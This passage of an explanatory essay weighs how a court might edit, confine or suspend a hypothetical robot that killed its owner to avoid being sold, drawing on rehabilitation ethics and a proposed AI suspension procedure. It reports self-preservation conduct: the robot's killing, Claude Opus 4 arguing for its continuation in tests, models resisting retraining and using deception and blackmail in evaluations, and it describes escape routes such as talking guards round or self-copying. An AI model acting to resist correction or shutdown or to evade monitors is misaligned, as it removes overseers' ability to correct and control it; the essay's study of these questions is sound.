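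A small edit to version C would do well on most of these tests. A murder is as grave for the victim as a fatal infection, and an afternoon of engineering costs less than decades of guarding. Nobody can be sure that version C would kill again, but Pugh and Douglas point out that states also quarantine people who may not be infected.

The edit is harder to justify under the requirement to use the least restrictive measure. Pugh and Douglas think treatment may compare well with prison, because prison keeps people from their families for years, whereas some treatments might need only a nasal spray. But suspending version C would also keep its neighbours safe, and would leave its values unchanged. As long as suspension is possible, the danger version C poses can justify holding it, but hardly editing it.

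Suppose instead that the robot had copied itself onto machines worldwide, and engineers could reach the copies only with an edit that spread from one to the next. Forced editing might then be the least drastic way to prevent more deaths. According to Robert Long's interview with 80,000 Hours, even Schwitzgebel, who thinks AIs with humanlike standing should be able to rebel, accepts that great danger can override objections to making AI systems fully compliant.

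### What gives a wish authority

The lawyer also has to show that a court should respect the refusal. Ligthart and colleagues list three usual requirements for valid consent: appropriate information, a competent person and a voluntary choice. A refusal needs less, because a doctor who has explained nothing can't treat a patient on the grounds that the patient hasn't understood. But if version C will spend decades in custody because it refused, someone should make sure that it meant to refuse. The court would need to examine whether the robot understands the choice, whether its answer is stable, whether it is under any pressure, and whether the wish is its own.

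To understand the proposal, version C has to know which motives the engineers would change and what else might change with them. If the engineers don't know, they should say so. Version C doesn't have to agree that the edit would improve it. Officials will be tempted to treat a refusal as proof that version C hasn't understood, so they should decide whether it is competent before they ask for its answer.

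A robot's wish is stable if it stays the same when different people ask about it, on different days and in different words. This is easier to check in a robot than in a human, because officials can restart the robot from the same record and ask again. But they could also keep restarting it until it gives the answer they want. Suppose that version C's thinking involves some randomness and that it would agree to the edit in only one restart out of fifty. An official who restarted it up to fifty times and stopped at the first yes would have about a 64% chance of getting one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The court should therefore insist on a record of every time anyone asked, because a signed consent form alone wouldn't reveal that the robot almost always refuses.

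Pressure matters most when someone offers the robot its freedom in exchange for being reprogrammed, as in one variant of version C below. It is harder to judge whether a wish is the robot's own, because whoever built the robot may have given it that wish.

### Wishes that the maker installed

A court might face two robots from the same maker that have each killed an owner. The maker trained one to welcome correction, and it tells the court it would gladly have its values changed. The maker trained the other to resist all changes so that competitors couldn't tamper with it, and it refuses. If the court follows both robots' wishes, the maker will have decided the outcome of each case before the crime happened. If the court ignores both because somebody installed their wishes, it may have to ignore every robot's wishes, and perhaps those of people whose parents strongly shaped what they want.

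Philosophers have argued about a similar robot that wants to serve. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen defends designing intelligent robots to want to serve human ends and using them as unpaid labour. He compares them to labradors, which enjoy fetching partly because people bred them to.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that labradors have plenty of desires that don't depend on ours, and often want to go on fetching after their owners have had enough. The servant he objects to is about as intelligent as a human. It enjoys its work and could leave at any time, but all its desires relate to serving people. It wants to vacuum because somebody else wants a clean room. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. He thinks someone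 whose desires all derive from another person's lacks self-respect and does not really govern herself. According to Bales, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) made a related point about AI servants that would give up their existence to satisfy a trivial human desire.

Long is less troubled by willing servants. Human servants have to give up things they want, which is why their masters have always needed threats or a false ideology. Nothing in a willing robot's psychology would conflict with its work, and it might enjoy writing our emails as much as we enjoy good food and a warm home.

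Bales asks only whether people should create such servants, not how to treat those that already exist. But his argument also casts doubt on the first robot's consent. If its maker trained it to want whatever the maker wants, its agreement only repeats the maker's wish, even if Long is right that the robot is perfectly happy.

This is hard to distinguish in kind from a human upbringing. Bales accepts that all our desires have outside causes, and that even deliberate shaping need not impair autonomy. He thinks the problem arises when the creator disrespects the created being's agency, for example by directing it at the creator's own desires. Good parents don't do this, because they have the child's flourishing in mind and leave it room to decide how to live. But some parents do, and Long mentions the idea of raising a child to vote for its parents' party and to like chess but no other game.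 Bales begins his paper with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state gives babies electric shocks after showing them flowers, so that they grow up to be useful workers who don't waste time on nature. Those babies are human, and their liking for factory work seems no more their own than the robot's liking for correction.

Most people are better off than a robot whose maker chose its wishes, because parents have only clumsy control over what their children want. Children meet teachers and friends who want other things for them, and most teenagers get some practice at disagreeing. A robot's maker could install one exact wish, test whether the training had worked, and leave out anything that might compete with it. A court could therefore ask how precisely the maker targeted this wish, whose interests it serves, and whether the robot could have lost it through experience.

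By these standards, the court learns little from whether a robot welcomes correction or resists it. But wrongly relying on a robot's consent is a more serious mistake than wrongly respecting its refusal. Reprogramming may remove the motives that would have led the robot to object later, whereas a robot whose refusal is respected keeps its values, and the court can ask again next year. When nobody can tell where a wish came from, it is safer to leave the robot's values alone, as long as the public can be protected in some other way.

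People may still have good reasons to build robots that welcome correction, since makers will need to fix their mistakes. But a robot's agreement could not justify correcting it if it was trained to agree, so the justification would have to be the danger it poses.

Version C is easier to judge if its makers gave it only a general liking for familiar places. In that case its refusal came from its life with the old man, and presumably from what it thought when the police explained the edit, so the refusal is about as much its own as most people's wishes are theirs.

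### The stated preferences of present systems

Existing AI models express preferences too, although nobody knows whether they have experiences or interests. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the *weights*, or learned settings, of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

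In a trial of these interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more guidance to users who had come to value a particular model. The company then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

The company went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to all paying users of the Claude website. It had expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company now reviews its essays and posts them unedited. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

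Opus 3 also said that it was at peace with its retirement. Anthropic warns that answers in these interviews can be biased by the context, by whether the model believes the interview is genuine, and by how far it trusts the company. A developer may also have trained the wishes into the model. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. Anthropic wrote that dealing with such behaviour partly means training models to relate to these situations more positively. If a company trains a model to be calm about retirement, the model's later statement that it is calm is mainly evidence that the training worked.

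In tests, models have sometimes acted to avoid being retrained or replaced. Such actions may be better evidence of a lasting aim than what a model says in an interview, but they don't show that the model minds being changed. It would help if people outside the company that built the model asked it the same questions in many different ways and compared its answers with its behaviour. For now, a model's statement that it is content, or that it objects, is weak evidence about what would be good for it.

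The blog post *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's commitments a good precedent but doubts how much keeping the weights achieves directly. Keeping them would at least let the company run a retired model again if better evidence showed that it had interests.

### Four answers from version C

In the original story, version C refuses the edit. Suppose it understands the edit, has given the same answer for months, and hasn't been threatened. The court should then leave its values alone, even if its reasons are poor and it thinks the old man deserved to die, just as Andy can decline his injection without good reasons. This doesn't entitle version C to go home, and how long the state may hold it is a question about confinement. Officials may repeat the offer from time to time and argue with the robot about it, but repeating it every hour would wear the robot down.

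In a second variant, version C asks for the edit. It regrets the death and fears it will do the same thing again if another owner decides to sell it. The edit would help it live by values it already holds. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that offenders have a moral right to be offered brain treatments that would help rehabilitate them. If version C has a similar right, a state that could make the edit but kept the robot locked up unchanged would be wronging it. The court should still check that nobody trained it to ask. It should also make the smallest edit that would work, since the robot can ask for a larger one later. A robot full of remorse might ask to have its whole character replaced, which it might not survive.

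The third version C would rather be deleted than changed. It may see its attachment to the house as essential to who it is, as Parfit's young nobleman saw his ideals, and think that the edited robot would be somebody else. This is a good reason not to edit it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to delete it. A hospital must usually let a competent patient refuse life-saving surgery, but in many countries it may not give him a lethal injection, even if he asks for one. Unlike the patient, version C isn't dying, so the state can respect its refusal by keeping it as it is, either running or suspended.

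Version C might answer that only deletion would protect it, because a suspended robot can't object if a later government decides to edit it. This fear is reasonable, but the state could reduce it by banning the editing of suspended robots and having someone independent of the maker hold the record. If version C still wanted deletion after several years, a country that allows assisted dying for people who are not terminally ill would struggle to justify refusing. But the court should be suspicious of a sudden request, especially if the maker would welcome the loss of evidence.

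The fourth version of C would rather keep its values, but it agrees to the edit so that it can go free this afternoon instead of spending forty years in a locked room. Human offenders have faced similar choices. Douglas quotes the legal writer Kari Vanderzyl, who calls offering sex offenders castration as an alternative to a long prison sentence "inherently coercive". The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, cited by Ligthart and colleagues, found it hard to speak of free and informed consent when a man's options were surgical castration or possibly indefinite confinement. The European Court of Human Rights has also doubted prisoners' consent. In a case against Turkey, it held that a detained woman could not be expected to go on resisting a gynaecological examination when the authorities had complete control over her.

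Bomann-Larsen (2011) argues in *Voluntary Rehabilitation?* that an offender can still give effective consent in such circumstances. This seems right, at least when the prison sentence is just. If version C deserves forty years anyway, the offer gives it an option it didn't have before, and forbidding it to accept would leave it worse off by its own standards. But if the judge would normally impose ten years and threatens forty to make the robot agree, its consent is obtained by a threat and should not count. The court could guard against this by fixing the sentence before anyone mentions the edit.

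Bomann-Larsen adds that the person making the offer must have the right relationship to the person receiving it. A wife can tell her husband that she will stay if he stops gambling, but it would be inappropriate for a stranger to make him that offer. She concludes that the state should offer only treatment aimed at the behaviour for which it convicted the offender. In *Neurotechnological Behavioural Treatment of Criminal Offenders*, Ryberg and Petersen (2011; Thomas Petersen, not the defender of robot servants) find this too strict. They ask why the state may offer treatment to prevent the offender from repeating the first crime but not from committing a different crime that is likely soon, since preventing either is equally the state's business. They also think that her main reason, that an improper offer fails to treat someone as a moral equal, is too vague to separate proper offers from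 improper ones.

Their objection is convincing for other crimes. If version C was also planning to burn down the maker's offices, an offer could reasonably cover that. But Bomann-Larsen's limit would still protect the robot if the maker also wanted the bargain to remove the robot's objection to being sold. Wanting not to be sold is not a crime, so the state has no right to ask version C to trade that wish for its release. The maker has even less right to ask, and should not be the one to make the offer.

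### Approval after the change

Suppose the court ignores version C's refusal and orders the edit, and the robot thanks the engineers the next day. Its thanks would not show that the edit was right. Beth, Mele's brainwashed philosopher, also approves of her new life, but that doesn't make what her dean did to her acceptable, because he gave her the standards by which she approves of it. Engineers could likewise deliberately include gratitude in version C's edit. If later approval were enough to justify an edit, they could justify any edit by making it thorough enough.

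A robot's approval of an edit carries more weight when it comes from values that the edit left alone. A drug addict whose family forces him into treatment may thank them a year later because he can look after his children again. He loved his children before the treatment, so his gratitude doesn't depend on anything the doctors put into him. Version C might similarly have cared about its patients all along. If engineers weakened only its attachment to the house, and it was then glad to be looking after people again, that would be some evidence that the edit had been good for it, although it would not amount to consent.

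If the engineers kept a record of version C from before the edit, the court could also restart it, show it a year of the edited robot's life and ask what it thought. It might say that it had been wrong to be afraid, or it might be appalled. If it were appalled, there would be two robots with different wishes about which of them should continue, and the court would have to consider that before restarting it. But if the court asks only the edited robot, it will be relying on an opinion that the engineers could choose when they made the edit.

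## Confining the robot

If version C's refusal of the edit is informed and steady, its values should stay as they are. But it has killed a man in his sleep, so the neighbours can fairly ask what will stop it from killing again. The usual answer for a human murderer is to lock him up and leave his mind alone. A robot can be confined in several different ways, and in one of them it would experience nothing.

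### Four ways to confine a robot

*Physical custody* means keeping the robot's body in a locked room while its mind runs as usual. If all of version C's thinking happens on hardware in its chest, this is much like prison, because it loses the house, its work and most of its company. It might escape by talking a guard into opening the door, or by copying itself elsewhere if nobody had removed its transmitter. If its mind runs on a distant server, locking up the body does little to confine it.

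A court could instead *cut off its networks and tools*. Version C killed with a bottle of sedative, so engineers might remove its hands, or only its access to medicines, and let it keep living among people. Losing access to medicines is about as serious as a driving ban. But a robot with no hands, no network and nobody to talk to would be in something close to solitary confinement. A robot without hands could also still do harm by talking, for example by telling a confused patient who had taken his pills that he hadn't.

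In a *virtual setting*, the robot's mind runs inside a simulated world. Alexander and Simon suggest that a robot in quarantine might enjoy a virtual reality of its choice, unless the risk of escape is too high or its hardware can't support one. Version C might choose the old man's house. If officials let it believe the house was real, they would be deceiving it, as OpenMind deceived Emma. If they told it the truth, it might see little point in cooking for a patient who doesn't exist. A simulated patient with feelings would be worse, because the state would have created someone for version C to look after and possibly kill. People outside would still be in danger, because version C might find a flaw in the software or persuade a technician to let it out.

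*Suspension* stops the robot's mind but keeps a full record of it. It causes no boredom or loneliness, and the main remaining danger is that somebody steals or restarts the record. But version C would wake with the same motives, whereas human prisoners often become less violent as they age, and a chaplain can argue with them while they are in prison.

A court could order some of these measures without deciding anything about the robot's mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, and sell it if the owner doesn't settle the claim. The paper imagines an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then causes harm, and suggests that a court could "arrest" its core software in the same way.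 This would work well for a system that feels nothing. But version C, unlike a ship kept in harbour, would lose something by being confined, so a court that held it for years would owe it a better reason than the lack of anyone else to answer for the harm.

### When imprisonment would be justified

To protect the public, a state could justifiably confine a robot for years if four conditions held:

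1. The robot is a person, or there is a serious chance that it is one.
2. A court has found it guilty of a serious crime, or has strong proof that it is dangerous.
3. It refuses the reprogramming that would make it safe.
4. Nothing milder would protect the public.

If the robot is clearly not a person, the state has better options, such as repairing version A or retraining version B.

If the robot is neither guilty nor dangerous, confining it wrongs an innocent party. For example, if the greedy nephew had swapped the labels on the bottles, and version C had given the overdose believing it was the usual dose, the robot should be allowed to return home.

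If version C accepted an edit and the tests showed that it had worked, locking the robot up would no longer protect anyone. The daughter might still want it locked up, but only because of what it had done.

Version C's lawyer would have the best chance by disputing the requirement that no milder measure would be enough. The robot killed to prevent a sale. If it is a person, nobody should have been able to sell it, and a law against selling such robots would remove the situation in which it killed. The prosecutor could answer that the robot might lose its home in other ways, for example if the house burned down or its next patient moved in with his son. A court might therefore send version C to a supervised household where it has no access to medicines and gets a long warning before any move. The state should confine it only if there is good evidence that this would not be enough. Such evidence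 may well exist, since a robot that kills to keep its home might kill to keep other things.

The requirement of refusal and the requirement that no milder measure would work apply only if the purpose of confinement is safety. Someone who thinks murderers deserve prison would imprison version C even if it had become harmless.

### Prison and quarantine

The law already distinguishes detention for safety from punishment. Kolber (2013), an American legal scholar, discusses *United States v. Salerno*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that lets judges detain dangerous people before trial. The Court regarded this detention as regulation, not punishment. Detention and punishment may feel much the same to the person confined, but they differ in when he is released and how the state may treat him. A sentence should reflect the crime and end on a known date, even if people still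 fear the prisoner. Detention for safety should end when the danger does, which may be soon or never, and it gives no reason to make the detainee uncomfortable.

Some philosophers would abolish the punishment and keep the detention. Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, defends a proposal that builds on the work of Derk Pereboom. Both deny that anyone has the kind of free will that would make him deserve to suffer just because he knowingly did wrong. Pereboom's argument has four steps:

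1. Criminals are not responsible for their crimes in the sense that would make them deserve to suffer for them.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible for having caught them.
3. The state may still quarantine such carriers in some circumstances, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, the state may detain a dangerous criminal even though he is not responsible in that sense.

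The denial of free will is the most disputed part, but people who believe in free will can still use the comparison. If danger can justify detaining a blameless disease carrier, it can justify detaining a robot whose blame is in doubt. A court could therefore hold version C even if it could not decide whether the robot's motives were its own. Caruso thinks it makes no difference to desert whether motives come from natural causes or from a manipulator, so neither a robot with motives from a factory nor a man with motives from his genes and upbringing deserves punishment.

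The quarantine model also limits what the state may do. Caruso requires the least restrictive measure that protects people, so the state could at most monitor a robot that might break crockery but do nothing worse. The state should try to rehabilitate the people it detains, just as doctors should try to cure the people they quarantine. If someone can't be rehabilitated and must be held indefinitely for safety, the state may not make his life more miserable than holding him requires. Caruso also wants governments to remove the causes of crime, such as poverty and homelessness, so that they seldom need to detain anyone. For robots like version C, one obvious cause is that other people can sell them.

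The duty to rehabilitate is hard to combine with suspension, because a suspended robot can't learn. A state that followed Caruso's model would have to wake version C from time to time, perhaps in a virtual setting, and give it a chance to change its mind.

The legal scholar Michael Corrado shares Caruso's doubts about free will but thinks Caruso's quarantine model gives the state too much power. Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, explains Corrado's two main objections. The model would let the state detain competent people who have committed no crime and shown no clear intention to commit one. It would also hold offenders until state psychologists judged them safe, with no maximum term. Corrado points out that the Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany used similar powers to control their citizens.

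Corrado would set fixed terms of confinement in the criminal code, short at first and longer for repeat offenders. The terms would be deliberately harsh, so that offenders learn they have broken the law and then decide for themselves whether to reform. Since Corrado thinks no offender deserves this treatment, he would also compensate them, as a state compensates someone whose land it takes for a road. Lemos doubts that people who no longer believe anyone deserves punishment would prefer this system. They might want the greater protection that quarantine offers, and quarantine would be more comfortable for the people confined.

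Corrado's complaint about detaining the innocent is stronger for robots than for people. Pereboom and Caruso imagine a reliable brain scan that shows a man is virtually certain to rape and murder soon. No such scan exists, but engineers could run copies of a robot through a simulated sale and count the killings. If version C's settings failed that test, several thousand other robots might fail it too, and the quarantine model might allow the state to detain them all. Corrado's remedy works less well. Six harsh weeks might frighten version C, if it can be frightened, but it would then go free with its motives unchanged. A reasonable compromise would adopt Corrado's rule about who may be detained and Caruso's rule about how to treat them. The state could then detain version C because it has killed, and could also detain a robot that threatened to kill anyone who tried to sell it.

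The old man's daughter might object to such comfortable confinement. Lemos describes a criminal quarantine in which people could see friends and family, train for jobs and earn money. In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick finds a troubling tension in the model, because protecting offenders' dignity may further undermine that of their victims. A public trial, at which a court states what version C did and that it was wrong, would give the daughter part of what she is owed, but not the feeling that the robot had been punished for it.

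### Ten years by which clock

If a court did sentence version C to ten years as a punishment, it would have to specify whether it meant ten calendar years or ten years of the robot's experience. Version C talks with people at a normal pace, so it presumably thinks at about human speed. But a prison could run its mind faster or slower, which would lengthen or shorten the sentence as the robot experiences it.

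| Speed of the mind compared with a human's | Experienced time in ten calendar years | Calendar time needed for ten experienced years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 1,000 years | About 37 days |
| The same | 10 years | 10 years |
| One hundredth as fast | About 37 days | 1,000 years |
| Suspended | None | It would never end |

The philosopher Rebecca Roache wrote the blog post *Enhanced punishment* about two parents who had tortured and killed their four-year-old son. In it, she described uploading a convict's mind to a computer and running it a million times faster than normal, so that he could serve a thousand years in eight and a half hours. She later added a note that she did not advocate this. A reader objected that making those added years unpleasant enough to punish anyone would amount to psychological torture, and that a state willing to torture people could do it more cheaply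 with existing methods. The same objection applies to a prison that speeds up version C so that it finishes its sentence within days, and gives it nothing to do.

Lawyers have argued about a smaller version of this problem. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber argues that their punishments are the same in name only. He compares them to a penalty in which a blade sweeps across a room six feet above the floor, missing short offenders, cutting the hair of some taller ones and beheading the tallest. Ten calendar years of confinement would likewise punish robots unequally if they run at different speeds.

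Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, replies that people who punish because offenders deserve it can measure a sentence by the liberty it takes away rather than by how it feels. Even then, calendar time may be a poor measure of a robot's sentence. A mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human could do a hundred times as much with a free afternoon, at least if it lived among other fast minds, so a calendar year in prison arguably takes more liberty from it.

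In *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues against the view that an unpleasant experience is worse for someone because it feels longer, if its intensity, clock duration and everything else of value stay the same. On his account, an hour at the dentist that feels like two would be no worse than one that feels like an hour. But a robot running at a hundred times human speed has a hundred days' worth of thoughts, memories and disappointed hopes in a single day, so the other things that matter do not stay the same. Experienced time therefore still seems the better measure of how much a sentence burdens a running mind.

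Detention to protect the neighbours has to be measured in calendar time, because that is how they experience it. Follis, in *Happiness and Abolitionism*, quotes the philosopher Michel Foucault on penalties whose length depends on the "useful" transformation of the prisoner instead of the seriousness of the offence. On that approach, neither calendar time nor experienced time matters, and version C should be released once it would no longer kill to stay at home. A court with all of these aims could set the punishment in experienced years and decide separately how long the public needed protection. A robot that normally ran at a hundred times human speed would then finish a ten-year punishment in about 37 days, and if it was still dangerous, the state could suspend the robot without making it suffer further.

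The public might not accept a sentence that could let the daughter meet her father's killer in the street after 37 days. In *Should Paris Hilton Receive a Lighter Prison Sentence Because She's Rich?*, Montag and Sobek (2015) ran an experiment on how people understand punishment. They concluded that the public might accept fines adjusted to the offender's experience but was unlikely to accept prison terms adjusted in this way. They were asking about human offenders, and the difference between a robot's ten years and everyone else's 37 days is far larger than the differences between people.

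For version C itself, the simplest rule is to forbid the prison to change the robot's speed. Otherwise officials could multiply a sentence by speeding the robot up, without going back to the judge, or cut it to a few weeks by slowing the robot down to save electricity.

It is less clear whether a sentence that the robot never experiences would punish it at all. On Kolber's account, the suspension itself adds nothing to the sentence's severity, because the robot doesn't experience it. If a sentence takes away liberty, as Simons thinks, ten years of suspension takes away ten years of it. But version C doesn't age, so it mainly loses its place in the world. It would wake to find the house sold and the people it knew ten years older or dead. This is a kind of exile, which states have used as a punishment. But it is a poor way to match a penalty to a crime, because once everything version C cared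 about has gone, another thirty years takes nothing more from it.

There is also some philosophical doubt about whether a suspended robot experiences nothing. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes questions from the philosopher Derek Shiller about pausing a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience. The experience might stretch across the gap, or the subject might feel nothing during it. Standard models of digital computation can't settle this, because they include the number of steps but not how long each one takes. It seems more likely that the robot would feel nothing, since nothing is happening in its mind. But if the experience did stretch, suspending a terrified robot would be a catastrophe for it. Officials could guard against this with almost no effort by letting the robot calm down before they suspended it.

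### Alexander and Simon's procedure

A state that wanted to suspend robots would need rules about who decides and when. In October 2026, Alexander and Simon proposed such rules for AI systems that the law recognises as natural persons. They drew mostly on American law about quarantine and the commitment of dangerous mentally ill people.

Before anyone gets hurt, a specialised AI system that is not itself a person would watch the AI persons for published signs of danger. Each AI person would also promise to report itself if it noticed that it was developing dangerous goals. If the signs appeared, the monitoring system would immediately suspend the robot for a limited time. Under this scheme, version C should have reported itself on Tuesday evening, when it first thought of killing the old man, and it would have been switched off throughout Wednesday night.

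The suspended robot needs someone to speak for it. Every AI person could name a representative in advance, a human or another AI. The government would keep a register, as governments already do for people who cannot act for themselves. Nobody would have told a household robot like version C to name a representative, so the review committee would choose one for it. The committee should not choose anyone from the company that made the robot, or the heirs who hope to sell it.

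A board of humans and AI persons would then hold a hearing. The representative could examine the evidence, argue against it and appeal. If the security risk was low enough, the robot could attend in a virtual room. The board would either restart the robot or keep it suspended, and would have to review any suspension at set intervals. Alexander and Simon add that the law might require the government to spend a certain amount each year on finding ways to return suspended robots to society.

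They compare compulsory retraining with the psychiatric treatment that courts sometimes impose on human patients. They expect retraining to be controversial and want courts to examine it as strictly as possible. They also think it may be possible to tell education from brainwashing, in which case the state would have to use education wherever it could. Even with that limit, the state would have more power over version C's values than it should have as long as suspension keeps the neighbours safe.

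If the robot has already done serious harm, as version C has, a trial follows the emergency suspension. The standard of proof would be higher than at a preventive hearing, because the penalties might include permanent alteration or deletion. An acquitted robot would be reactivated and released. Ideally the robot would take part in its trial through a virtual courtroom, although Alexander and Simon accept that this might not always be secure. Its presence is important because only version C knows what it was thinking on the night of the killing, and a representative who has never spoken to it could hardly defend it against a murder charge.

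### Weighing version C's case

The amount of procedure a robot is due depends on what it stands to lose. American courts decide such questions with a three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which Alexander and Simon think roughly covers the case of a suspended AI. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing, partly because he could have one later and recover the money if he won.

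The *private interest* is what the person would lose. A week's suspension is a small loss for version C, which could resume in mid-sentence, but an indefinite suspension is a very large one. The heirs might also sell the house while the robot was switched off, and that loss, unlike Eldridge's money, could not be refunded. A court could deal with this by ordering the heirs to wait.

Assessing the *risk of error* includes asking how much further safeguards would reduce it. The risk is high at first, because the police may have the wrong robot or may have mistaken an accident, such as the robot misreading a label, for murder. The best evidence is in records that the maker controls, and the maker may prefer blaming the robot to admitting that its product was faulty. An independent engineer with access to those records could rule out many mistakes within days, for much less than the cost of a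 long detention.

The *government's interest* covers both public safety and the cost of the procedure. On the night of the killing, safety is a strong reason to suspend version C without waiting for a judge. A week later, the robot is harmless, and the government has little reason left to hurry or skip the hearing.

Together these factors support suspending version C immediately and hearing its case soon afterwards, with an independent examination of its records. To keep it suspended for years as a danger, the government should have to present at least clear and convincing evidence, the standard the Supreme Court set for committing mental patients in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), and convicting it of murder would require stronger proof.

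### Prediction, and suspension without end

Alexander and Simon admit that detaining AI persons for what they might do may be the most controversial part of their proposal and will remind readers of *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. They point to existing practices that rely on predicting behavior, such as no-fly lists and COMPAS, a program that scores an offender's risk of reoffending. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court also allowed a state to keep confining a dangerous sex offender after his prison term. These examples show that courts tolerate prediction, but several of them are controversial.

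A prediction can justify a short emergency suspension much more easily than a long one, because even a good test can flag more harmless robots than dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 robots would kill to prevent a sale, and that a test catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 55 robots, of which 50 would be harmless. Suspending all 55 for a few days for closer examination might be reasonable, since the harmless ones would lose little. Suspending them for ten years would be a grave injustice to the 50, if they are persons.

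Long suspensions also tend to continue. Kenneth Donaldson spent almost fifteen years in a Florida mental hospital although he was not dangerous and repeatedly asked for his release. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), one of the precedents that Alexander and Simon cite, the Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely outside. A suspended robot could not ask a court for its release. It would cost little to store, and no politician would lose votes by leaving it there. Reviews might be reduced to signing a form each year. One protection would be to make each suspension order expire, so that the robot wakes in secure custody unless the government proves its case again. The robot's representative would also need money and the right to sue.

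### The dispute about the off-switch

Alexander and Simon name four other critics who worry more about people than about robots, and who have recently warned that rights for AI could prevent humans from switching off a dangerous system: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. They fear that if a powerful system had a right to exist, it might do irreversible damage while its lawyers fought the shutdown in court.

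Alexander and Simon reply that humans would keep their rights to life and security, which states have a duty to protect. Suspending an AI restricts only its liberty, so in an emergency officials could suspend it without a judge's prior approval and hold the hearing afterwards, as they already do when detaining people.

Some supporters of AI rights argue that although switching off an AI without rights takes less paperwork, the AI may resist, and security officers would rather do the extra paperwork for a cooperative AI than face a dangerous one. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that any AI has moral status. It cites evaluations in which leading models resorted to deception and blackmail in scenarios deliberately constructed to threaten their goals or continued operation. If people keep deploying such systems without credible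 ways to control them, it argues, limits on coercion and deletion become a rational way to reduce conflict. A critic could instead conclude from the same evaluations that people should stop deploying these systems.

The legal part of the reply is convincing. The critics' argument requires a right to keep running, and a right to continue existing does not imply one. The practical part is weaker, because the proposal relies on robots to report themselves. Version C killed to stay in the house, and reporting itself would have taken it out of the house that same evening. A promise that it would wake up again one day would not have given it what it wanted. Self-reporting would work best for robots horrified by their own dangerous thoughts, and those are probably not the robots people most need to catch.

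For the monitoring system, Alexander and Simon suggest Scientist AI, a design from Bengio's own research group, LawZero, that would combine great problem-solving ability with few lasting goals and few ways of acting on the world. But the power to disable any AI person within seconds would be a very important way of acting on the world. The design would fit the task better if the system only raised the alarm and a human pressed the switch, though this would be slower.

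Alexander and Simon concede that the scheme also depends on people accepting its burdens and on AI persons accepting limits on their freedom. They do not recommend building such beings and call their proposal a plan B in case a ban fails. The critics could accept this and still oppose rights for a system that could evade the switch. But the switch works on a home-care robot in police custody, so holding a hearing the following week endangers nobody.
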